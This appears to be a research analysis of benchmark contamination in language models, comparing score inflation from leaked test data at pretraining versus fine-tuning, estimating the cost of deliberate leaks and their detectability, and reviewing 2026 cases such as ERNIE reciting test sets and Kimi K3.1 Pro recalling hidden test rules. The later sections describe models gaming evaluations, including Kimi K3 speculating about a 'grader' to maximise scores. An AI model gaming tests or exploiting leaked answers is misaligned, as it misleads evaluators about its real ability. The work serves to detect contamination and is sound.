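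The "natural" rate is probably too high for MuSR, since Olmo 3's post-training data contains no natural duplicates of it. The rate is surprising even for MBPP, because four duplicates of each of the 420 questions used in the experiments would make 1,680 duplicates in every 10,000 examples. Either about a sixth of the data duplicates MBPP, or many examples count as duplicates of several questions. Ten passes over four duplicates also expose the model to each problem 40 times, many more than in ordinary fine-tuning.

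### Light and heavy exposure

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning on a whole test set. The light version mixed three copies of the test with 20,000 OpenOrca examples and trained for one pass. The heavy version trained on the test alone for three passes, so the models saw each question three times either way. The averages below cover ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

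| Benchmark | Raw gain, light (points) | Raw gain, heavy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| RepliQA (invented people and places) | 26.5 | 38.4 |

Heavy exposure produced the larger gain in all 50 combinations of model and benchmark. The number of exposures was the same, so the difference must come from the other training data, which dilutes the test questions and gives the model other things to learn between repetitions.

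These are raw gains, because Sun and colleagues trained on every test question and left no unseen half for comparison. On GSM8K, much of the gain could come from practice, as it did for LLaMA2-7B. RepliQA is a better guide to memorisation because its answers are invented facts, so practice on some questions should help little with others. On RepliQA, the light version raised Yi-1.5-34B's score by 83.1 points and Falcon3-10B's by 0.8. The gains vary so much between models that no single figure can describe the effect of three exposures in fine-tuning.

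Sun and colleagues intend the light version to represent accidental contamination in pretraining and the heavy version to represent deliberate cheating, but both versions introduce the test questions during fine-tuning. Even in the light version, test questions make up between 11% and 17% of the examples, a far larger share than any leak in a real pretraining corpus. The experiment compares two degrees of dilution at one stage, so it can't show how the effect of contamination differs between stages.

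### The same test data at both stages

No published experiment appears to give one model the same number of exposures in pretraining and in fine-tuning and then measure both effects in the same way. Palavalli and colleagues came closest with GPT-2 Large. They divided each of five datasets into three parts of equal size: one for training, one for testing and one spare. They then trained these versions of the model:

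- **Leak in fine-tuning:** the model fine-tuned on the test part. The comparison model fine-tuned on the training part.
- **Leak in pretraining:** the model continued pretraining on the test part, mixed with 10,000 web texts, then fine-tuned on the training part. The comparison model had the spare part in place of the test part.

Each comparison model was trained as much as the contaminated one, so the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of how much contamination raised the score. The first three datasets test summarisation, which Palavalli's group scored with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The last two test question answering about a text, scored as the percentage of exact matches.

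| Dataset | Inflation from pretraining (points) | Inflation from fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| SAMSum | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| XSum | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| SQuAD | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| Children's Book Test | 7.9 | 34.9 |

The leak in fine-tuning had at least four times the effect of the leak in pretraining on every dataset. Of the pretraining results, only the one for the Children's Book Test clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs. This comparison is the best direct evidence that test data raises the final score more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, though it comes from one small model from 2019.

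The experiment does not show why the pretraining leak raised scores less. Palavalli et al. do not report the number of passes at each stage, so one model may have seen the leaked data more often. The model with the leak in pretraining was also fine-tuned on clean questions afterward, while the other model stopped training right after it learned the test answers. Without a score from just before the clean fine-tuning, we cannot tell whether the first model learned less from the leak or forgot more afterward.

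### The same dose at different points in pretraining

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) studied contamination only during pretraining and varied when it occurred. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation test sets 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through. In other runs, they spread the copies between the 30% and 90% points. They measured the results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference.

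Copies of the test data seen early in training caused the largest immediate jump, up to 60 BLEU points, but most of it faded. Late copies caused a smaller jump but left a larger gain at the end of training, and copies spread throughout training left the largest final gain. In the final models, contamination added up to 30 points to the larger model's score and about 9 to the smaller model's. The larger model gained up to 26 points more on the leaked test than on the following year's test, so most of its gain on the leaked test was inflation.

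The researchers suggest that early copies have more immediate effect because the learning rate is higher then. They add that fine-tuning experiments, which measure the effect right after exposure, may exaggerate what the same leak would do in pretraining. This also makes the stages harder to compare, because pretraining results usually measure the effect that remains after much more training, while fine-tuning results measure it at its peak.

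They also inserted the original sentences without their translations, or the translations without the originals, and neither raised scores consistently. Yang and colleagues found the same for code when they tested LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model, on problems from the models' own pretraining data. Both models scored roughly 6% to 22% higher on these problems than on altered versions, but only if the problem and its solution had appeared together in that data. Scores rise when a model learns the link from question to answer, which can happen at either stage.

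### The stages side by side

The table below brings together the main results. Figures are percentage points of inflation unless marked otherwise.

| Stage | Model | Copies | Type of test | Gain at once | Gain in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.6 billion parameters, from scratch | 4, scattered | Multiple choice | Not measured | 15.6 |
| Pretraining | OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 4, scattered | Multiple choice | Not measured | About 1 |
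| Pretraining | OLMo-7B | 4 | Multiple choice | 17 (raw) | About 2 after 25,000 more steps (raw) |
| Pretraining | 34 to 344 million | 10 or fewer | MATH | Not measured | Near 0 |
| Pretraining | 8 billion | Up to 100 | Translation | Up to 60 BLEU (raw) | Up to 30 BLEU (raw) |
| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, 0.5 to 4 billion | 5 | GSM8K and MBPP | Sharp rise | Near 0, then up to 4 after post-training (raw) |
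| Continued pretraining | GPT-2 Large | Passes not stated | Questions about a text | Not measured | 0.9 and 7.9 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 Large | Passes not stated | Questions about a text | 14.0 and 34.9 | Same, as training ended |
| Fine-tuning | LLaMA2-7B | 1 and 5, passes not stated | GSM8K | 10.0 and 79.6 | Same |
| Fine-tuning | Olmo 3 7B | Exact copies, passes not stated | MBPP | 14.2 | Same |
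| Fine-tuning | Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 7 to 9 billion | 4 semantic duplicates, 10 passes | MuSR | 3.3 to 5.5 | Same |
| Fine-tuning | Ten models, 3 to 34 billion | 3 | Five benchmarks | 5 to 38 (raw) | Same |

Most of these rows can't be compared with each other. The translation result uses a different scale. The raw gains include the effect of practice, so they are too high to compare with the inflation figures. The MuSR row concerns semantic duplicates, while nearly all the others concern exact copies. The 79.6 points for LLaMA2-7B would be impossible on a multiple-choice test where a clean model already scores 50%, because only 50 points are left to gain.

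The final column also mixes figures from models at different stages of training. The fine-tuned models had no further training, but a commercial model might next go through reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments measured how much of the gain would survive that. Most of the pretraining figures come from base models that had not yet been fine-tuned. Studies by Kocyigit and Yildirim and by Schaeffer and colleagues found that clean post-training can raise or lower those figures.

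The two GPT-2 Large rows can be compared, with the reservations above, and OLMo-7B can be roughly compared with the ten fine-tuned models on their multiple-choice tests. OLMo-7B gained 17 points immediately after four copies in the middle of pretraining. The ten models gained between 5 and 18 points on average after three diluted exposures in fine-tuning, and between 9 and 30 after three undiluted ones. These are raw gains on different benchmarks, but the immediate effects are similar in size. The large difference comes later, when OLMo-7B loses most of its gain.

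### Whether the stage or its position explains the gain

A model could learn more or less from a copy of a test item in fine-tuning than from one in pretraining. One reason to expect less is that fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate, which weakens the effect of each example, as it did for test items that appeared late in training in Magar and Schwartz's BERT experiments.

Batches are much smaller in fine-tuning, however, and Magar and Schwartz also found that large batches reduced exploitation. In the translation experiments, each update covered 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. A 200-token test question would be about 0.01% of that batch, compared with 3% of a fine-tuning batch of 32 examples of similar length. It is hard to predict which influence is stronger, because training algorithms such as AdamW rescale each update.

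Current evidence supports the claim that test data in fine-tuning usually raises the finished model's score more than a few copies of it in a long pretraining run. It does not establish that fine-tuning teaches the answers more effectively. The rough agreement between OLMo-7B and the fine-tuned models suggests that most of the advantage comes from timing, since little or no training follows fine-tuning to undo what the model has learned.

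An experiment could settle whether the training method itself affects how much contamination raises scores. Researchers would expose copies of one base model to half a benchmark the same number of times, some in continued pretraining and others in fine-tuning. They would test each copy immediately, then train all of them on the same clean data and test them again. If the two groups' scores differed at the first test, the training method itself would matter.

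If fine-tuning is the last stage, a developer who wants a higher score doesn't need to know whether contamination there raises scores more because it comes last. The reason matters if a long reinforcement learning stage follows. If the advantage does depend on coming last, test questions would then raise scores more in the reinforcement learning data than in the fine-tuning data, provided the model can already solve them some of the time.

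## What contamination costs at each stage and who can cause it

The argument that contamination enters during fine-tuning also depends on cost. Many developers can afford to fine-tune a model repeatedly until its score is high enough, but few can afford to repeat pretraining. However, most of the price difference is the basic cost of training, which a developer pays whether or not the data contains a test set.

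### How much computation training takes

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about this many operations, each a single addition or multiplication:

$$C \approx 6NT$$

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, as *TESSERA v2* (2026) derives for a single layer:

1. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations.
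2. Training then works backwards to calculate how the layer's inputs affected the loss, which takes 2 more.
3. It calculates how each parameter affected the loss, which takes the last 2.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same count. The rule gives a slightly low total because it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% to 20% higher for the Llama 2 models.

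The rule also works for fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it by multiplying the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data by the number of passes. Masking the questions saves almost no compute because the model still processes them.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens requires

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

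The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, by the count of Schaeffer and colleagues. Three passes over it require

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 3 \times (1.4 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations,}$$

or about 3.6 million times fewer.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one operation costs $3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸, assuming a developer rents A100 GPUs at $1.50 an hour and achieves 40% of their maximum speed. Newer H100 GPUs are cheaper for the same work. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100, which they price at $2 an hour. The table applies both sets of figures to a 7-billion-parameter model.

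| Training | Tokens | Cost on A100s | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Mid-training of Olmo 3's length | 100 billion | $14,000 | $7,200 |
| Fine-tuning on a large dataset | 45 billion | $6,400 | $3,200 |
| Three passes over the MATH test set | 4.2 million | $0.60 | $0.30 |

These prices cover computing time for a run that works the first time, and actual projects cost more. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which Ettinger's team value at $2.75 million, including restarts after crashes and trial runs in post-training. Buying the hardware costs even more. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates $8.4 million for a 150-day run on H100s in Brazil or Mexico and $13.9 million for a 90-day run, which needs more GPUs. Electricity accounts for only about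 $100,000 of either total.

The largest models cost far more to train. The research group Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive runs now at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are very uncertain.

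Yax and colleagues contaminated Llama 1 7B by fine-tuning it for five to eight hours on one A100, which would cost $7.50 to $12 at $1.50 an hour. They also contaminated a Qwen2.5 model in about eight hours on one H100, or about $16 at $2 an hour. Half of that model's fine-tuning examples were copies of test questions. The team kept the cost down by training only a small set of added parameters.

### The cost of adding a test set

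The ratio of 3.6 million compares the compute for a whole pretraining run with the compute for training on the test data alone. A developer deciding where to cheat would compare the compute that the test data adds at each stage, which is nearly the same. Three copies of MATH in the pretraining data add 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, the same number as three passes over MATH in fine-tuning. If the copies replace other text, they add no operations.

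The same is true of the Llama experiment. Ten copies of each of the seven test questions made up 70 of about 52,000 examples, or 0.13%. If they took as long to process as the other examples, they accounted for less than 40 seconds of the five to eight hours of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can need fewer copies than pretraining for the same final gain, but this saves little money. At the A100 price, adding a hundred copies of MATH to the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $20. The main benefit of using fewer copies is that there is less for a search to find.

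### Repeating the attempt

A developer that deliberately adds test data to training may not get the score it wants the first time. To try again, it has to repeat the stage where it added the data and every later stage. The table gives a rough cost for each attempt, based on the times and GPU counts that Ettinger's team published for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It covers the stages up to and including one fine-tuning run, and further post-training would add the same amount to every row.

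| Stage where the test data enters | H100-hours per attempt | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,000 | $2.1 million |
| Mid-training | 71,000 | $141,000 |
| Long-context training | 34,000 | $68,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 9,200 | $18,000 |

Long-context training is a short stage on long documents between mid-training and fine-tuning. An attempt costs over 100 times as much in pretraining as in fine-tuning, and about eight times as much in mid-training as in fine-tuning. This gives fine-tuning a real cost advantage, though one far smaller than a factor of millions.

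Repeated fine-tuning is also normal. Ettinger's team ran four versions in parallel with different learning rates and chose among the results, and they repeated the other post-training stages too. The cost of an additional run that included test questions would therefore not stand out. A developer could even train the finished model on the MATH test set alone. Three passes would cost about $3 for a model with 32 billion parameters, though such narrow training could damage its other abilities.

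Developers can also make pretraining attempts cheaper. They save copies of the model during the run, so they can return to a late copy and repeat only the last part. They can test a leak on a small model first. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), which proposes an experiment on how pretraining text is formatted, estimates that three runs of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each would take 3,100 H100-hours. That is about $6,200 at $2 an hour, or 1.4% of the cost of pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

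Large companies already run many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models. A small trial of training on leaked data would use a negligible part of such a budget. But it might not predict the effect in the full run, because larger models gain more from each copy of the leaked data and longer training can erase the gain.

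Fine-tuning is also often the cheapest honest way to raise scores. Haupt and colleagues compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They estimated the cost of making the model more likely to answer each benchmark question correctly. Fine-tuning was cheapest for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third and pretraining for 14%.

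Those results come from small models, only three of which varied in pretraining, and the comparison did not involve leaked questions. They also somewhat weaken the case for cheating, because a developer with a few thousand dollars for fine-tuning can often raise the score without test data.

### Benchmarks published after pretraining

Fine-tuning can contaminate a model with a benchmark that did not exist during pretraining, as the Llama experiment demonstrated with questions published after the base model was trained. No amount of money can put such a benchmark into a finished pretraining run, which may be the strongest practical reason for a cheating developer to choose a late stage.

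A developer has a fairly long time to react to a new benchmark. Olmo 3 Think 32B went through about 47 days of base training and nine of post-training. After releasing it, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. A developer with a similar schedule could add a benchmark to the post-training data even if it appeared weeks after the base model was complete. Fine-tuning has no such advantage for an old benchmark such as MMLU, which was available long before current models began training.

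Dates can also help an auditor identify the stage. If a base model was finished before a benchmark appeared, exact copies of newly written questions must have entered later, unless someone leaked them before publication. The inference is weaker when the benchmark contains older questions, for example from competitions, which may have been on the web for years.

A late leak can also be confined to one version of a model. The Olmo team made Think, Instruct and other versions from the same base models, so test data in the base model's training could affect every version. Test data in Think's fine-tuning set could also affect Instruct, because the team started Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model, but test data in Instruct's own fine-tuning set would affect only Instruct. A developer could therefore submit a contaminated version to a leaderboard and sell a clean one. But if the developer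 also publishes the clean base model, auditors can compare the submitted version with it.

### Continued pretraining and mid-training

Continued pretraining means training a finished base model on more text in the same way. Its cost depends mainly on how much text the developer adds. Kocyigit and Yildirim used 25 billion tokens in their contamination experiment. By the rule above, training their 4-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $2,000 at the A100 price. A small company or a university group could afford this, so putting test data into pretraining-style text does not require the budget for a full pretraining run.

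Developers can also change the data in a late stage they already plan to run. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* suggests replacing 5 to 25 billion tokens of a 50-billion-token long-context stage with other text, which adds no training tokens because it is "a substitution rather than an addition". The paper proposes this for research, but substituting a leaked test set would likewise add no training tokens.

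Mid-training shares several advantages of fine-tuning. It happens late enough to include fairly recent benchmarks, and attempts are affordable for an organisation that can pretrain a model. The Olmo team's two mid-training runs together took about 1.5 days on 1,024 GPUs, including evaluation. This is about the same amount of compute as the four parallel fine-tuning runs, which used the same number of GPUs for 36 hours. The main disadvantages of cheating in mid-training are that the developer must repeat the later stages to see the effect on the final model, and that the leak may affect every version made from the mid-trained model.

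### Who can train at each stage

Few organisations can pretrain a model at the largest scale. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from about a dozen developers, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times the computation in the 7-billion-parameter example. The list runs only to mid-2025 and leaves out smaller models, so many more organisations can pretrain some kind of language model.

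By contrast, anyone who can rent a GPU can fine-tune an open model. The *Models* page of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. That total overstates the number of fine-tuned language models because it includes image models and compressed copies that involved no further training. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a selective index of notable open models, listed only 817 from 270 organisations in September 2026.

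Counts for one model family give a better idea of the ratio of derivatives to original models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and counts over 300,000 derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a lower figure from Hugging Face, 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. The difference may come from how each source defines a derivative. Even the lower figure works out to about 330 derivatives for every Qwen model, though many are probably compressed copies.

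Fine-tuned models outnumber pretrained ones, so if each had the same chance of contamination, most contaminated models would have been contaminated during fine-tuning. This would not show that developers with access to both stages prefer to cheat during fine-tuning, because most people who fine-tune open models don't do any pretraining.

Counting models also gives a lot of weight to ones that hardly anyone uses. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Derivatives can also inherit contamination from their base model, so a single leak in the pretraining of a popular Qwen model could affect thousands of models whose own developers never used a test question.

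More people can accidentally contaminate a model than can train one, because posting test questions online or publishing an instruction dataset that contains them can be enough.

### Who might notice

An insider who adds a test set to the training data has to keep colleagues from noticing it, and pretraining data has the most text to hide it in. One copy of the MATH test set would make up about one in every 4.2 million tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, one in 71,000 of its mid-training data, and one in 32,000 of a large, 45-billion-token fine-tuning dataset.

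These datasets are too large for people to read. At 250 words a minute and four tokens to every three words, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,100 years for the fine-tuning dataset and about 150,000 years for the pretraining data. Auditors therefore search with software, which can find exact copies in either dataset. A person can check a small fine-tuning set by hand. At ten seconds per example, looking through the 52,000 examples in Alpaca would take one person about 144 hours.

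The number of people involved may matter more than the amount of text. The Olmo 3 paper has more than 60 authors, while three researchers ran the LogProber experiments. A small fine-tuning team has fewer people who might object to cheating or report it than a large pretraining team does. But each member of a large team may know only part of the data, so one person responsible for one source among many could add a file without the others knowing.

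A developer can easily explain test questions in a web crawl as an accident, but they are harder to explain in fine-tuning data because the developer chose or generated the examples. Accidents still happen in fine-tuning, as NVIDIA's removal of 14,793 contaminated samples shows.

The damage from being caught could easily exceed the cost of computing. Cheating pays, in purely financial terms, only if

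$$B > c + pL$$

where $B$ is the value of the higher score, $c$ is the cost of the attempt, $p$ is the probability of discovery and $L$ is the loss if it happens. Suppose a company would lose $10 million in sales and investment after a scandal and puts the chance of discovery at 1%. The expected loss is $100,000, more than five times the cost of a fine-tuning attempt on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Such a company would care more about which stage is hardest to detect than about which is cheapest.

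Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model under an anonymous account has much less to lose. Both $c$ and $L$ can be close to zero, so even a small benefit, such as a brief lead on a public leaderboard, could be enough to motivate contamination.

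## Which stage the documented cases point to

Given the cost, score gains and risk of discovery, a developer who wanted to cheat would probably add test data late in training. Few documented cases reveal both the stage and the intent, so they provide only a limited check on this prediction. In 2026 researchers found the clearest evidence of leaked test sets in base models. They also found signs of leaked grading rules in a post-trained model and half of a test set in a public reinforcement learning dataset.

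### Base models that recite test sets

A team from the research group GAIR and from Xinxu AI published *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* in November 2026. They tested four public base models: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. Their continuation test works like this:

1. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark's test set.
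2. They let the model answer and then keep writing. Software normally stops a base model after its answer, because it would otherwise go on to produce more questions in the same format. The team switched this off, so the model wrote until it reached a length limit.
3. They compare the extra text with all the other questions in the test set, leaving out any that were in the input.
4. They repeat this for every test question and count how many different questions the model has recited.

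ERNIE reproduced real benchmark questions, whereas a clean base model that goes on writing questions should produce new ones. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its description and reference solution, including the misspelling "examble" from the original file. In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote exactly matched questions in the benchmark.

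A match requires the model to reproduce the whole question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer, together in one item. Differences in capitalization and spacing are allowed, but a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a working program that differs from the reference solution. Because the input contains no part of the question, a match is much better evidence of contamination than a model completing a question when given part of it.

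The table gives the share of each test set that the models recited. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
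| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for different benchmarks are not strictly comparable, because the length limit ranged from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA. A zero also does not show that a test set was absent from the training data, because the method detects only questions that a model can write out in full without a cue.

WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, produced false matches. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, but the GAIR team does not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

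### Scores without the recited questions

To estimate how much the models' scores depend on leaked questions, the team marked every recited question wrong and left the total number of questions unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(1-r_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly in an ordinary test, and $r_i$ is 1 if it recited that question in the continuation test.

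| Model | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Nearly three quarters of MiMo's loss comes from HumanEval, where its score drops from 98.8 to 25.8. The adjustment also deducts the false matches on WinoGrande, which account for over a third of DeepSeek's and Hy3's small losses.

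The adjustment can remove too much credit because it assumes that a model could not have solved any question it recited. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so only six could still count. It solved all six, but its adjusted score is only 3.7%.

ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval+ depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, with stricter tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions, but it recited both the question and the HumanEval+ solution in only 6.1% of cases, presumably because it had memorised the original solutions. Since a question counts as leaked only if the model also recites the solution, the adjusted score is 78.7%. If reciting the question alone were enough, it would be 1.2%.

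A fairer use of the same data is to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the rest. The published figures imply the following:

| Benchmark | Published score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | About 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

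On the GPQA questions it did not recite, ERNIE's accuracy is close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models score on the whole benchmark. This suggests the leak raised ERNIE's GPQA score by about nine points, far less than the 26 points that the adjustment removes. The recited questions make almost no difference to its OpenBookQA score.

This comparison could understate the leak's effect, because ERNIE may have memorised some answers without being able to recite the full questions. On MBPP, for example, it solved 92% of the problems it had not recited, while the other models scored 72% to 77% on the whole set. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because short questions are easier to recite and may be easier to answer.

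### Where the ERNIE and MiMo leaks entered

All four are labelled as base models, so the GAIR team conclude that the test sets entered during pretraining. For ERNIE and MiMo, the label is strong but limited evidence, because a model labelled as base may also have gone through mid-training.

Another clue is that ERNIE recited the questions in the order of the OpenBookQA file, even though the question numbers in that file jump around. A model can learn such an order only if consecutive questions were in the same training text. Fine-tuning examples are usually shuffled and contain one question each, so they would not teach the order. A plain-text copy of the file would teach it, whether the copy came from a web page or from a question-and-answer collection that the developer added in mid-training.

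A copy of the benchmark late in pretraining is plausible because the Hubble models best retained text inserted late and lost text inserted early. But many copies spread throughout pretraining could have the same effect. Someone with access to Baidu's earlier checkpoints could settle this by running the continuation test on one saved just before mid-training.

MiMo's leak could be accidental. It is heavy on HumanEval and slight on the other benchmarks, and HumanEval is a small file that all four models reproduced in part, so many copies of it are probably in circulation. ERNIE reproduced large parts of four unrelated test sets, two of which the other models did not reproduce at all. A web crawl explains that pattern less well, since the other developers presumably crawled much of the same web. A question collection that included test splits, as Flan did when the Olmo team examined it, would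 fit better. It is unclear whether anyone at Baidu knew what was in such a collection.

These cases also point to a gap in the argument that a cheating developer would choose fine-tuning, because that argument considers only the finished model's score. A developer who wants the base model to score well, for example because other companies choose base models to build on, has to add the test data before fine-tuning begins.

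### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The main recent case in post-training concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4.0. In each task, an AI agent works in a computer terminal, and tests that the agent cannot see then check the result. The dataset is hosted online, so developers and crawlers can probably see the tests.

On November 3, 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. According to the GAIR team's summary, K3.1 Pro presented rules that exist only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. The previous model, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

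The GAIR team repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. A language model judged whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that was neither in the task nor in anything the agent had read while working. In a second version, the researchers wrote the beginning of the agent's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had been given.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
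| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

These are percentages of tasks, while the 23.3% is a percentage of attempts. The numbers in the first row are small, but a difference that large would arise only about 2% of the time if both models were equally likely to state hidden rules.

In one task, the agent had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, yet the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is not conclusive, because music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, and a capable model could guess them. Asking a model to list its instructions can also lead it to make some up.

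The model's answer to a task about measuring beta radioactivity is harder to explain as a guess. While solving the task normally, the model considered a correction to its calculation and gave a physical reason for it, but then rejected it on the grounds that the instructions forbade it. The task contained no such rule, and the answer without the correction fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

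A model could also state a benchmark's hidden rules because it habitually guesses what a grader wants. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on biology benchmarks. K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and used many tokens trying to infer what the evaluation's writer intended. But K3 hardly ever stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, so this habit alone does not explain K3.1 Pro's behaviour. K3.1 Pro might be better at guessing, but continuing to apply a rule after the task contradicts it looks more like memory.

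The GAIR team also replicated MaxxBench, a test by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo that is sometimes cited alongside this one. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks that agents have been tested on before. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Drops like these can come from heavy practice on familiar tasks, and the changes may also have made the tasks harder, so the results are not evidence that either model trained on the tests.

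### Whether the Kimi leak came from post-training

The GAIR team attributes the Kimi evidence to post-training, but it did not run the same test on a base model, so it cannot rule out that the hidden rules were in the pretraining data.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the two models share the same pretraining, and a leak there should have affected both. Yet K3 stated a hidden rule on only one task in normal use, so the difference between them most likely arose in post-training.

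However, Kocyigit and Yildirim found that clean post-training can bring out answers a model memorised in pretraining, so K3 might have held the rules without showing them. Moonshot may also have changed more than the reinforcement learning. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments used to develop K3.1 Pro. That corpus could be fine-tuning data or more pretraining-style text.

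Even if the leak came from post-training, it could have entered through either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning:

- **Reinforcement learning:** if the training environments included Terminal-Bench tasks with their tests, solutions that broke a hidden rule would earn no reward. Training would make the model more likely to follow the rule, and to mention it while reasoning, without ever showing it the test file.
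- **Fine-tuning:** a teacher model that could read the tests might write solutions that mention the rules. The student would then learn to treat those rules as part of the task.

K3.1 Pro's behaviour is consistent with contamination during either pretraining or fine-tuning, and nobody has published evidence that distinguishes between them. Moonshot does not seem to have replied publicly to the findings, so it is also unknown whether any leak was deliberate.

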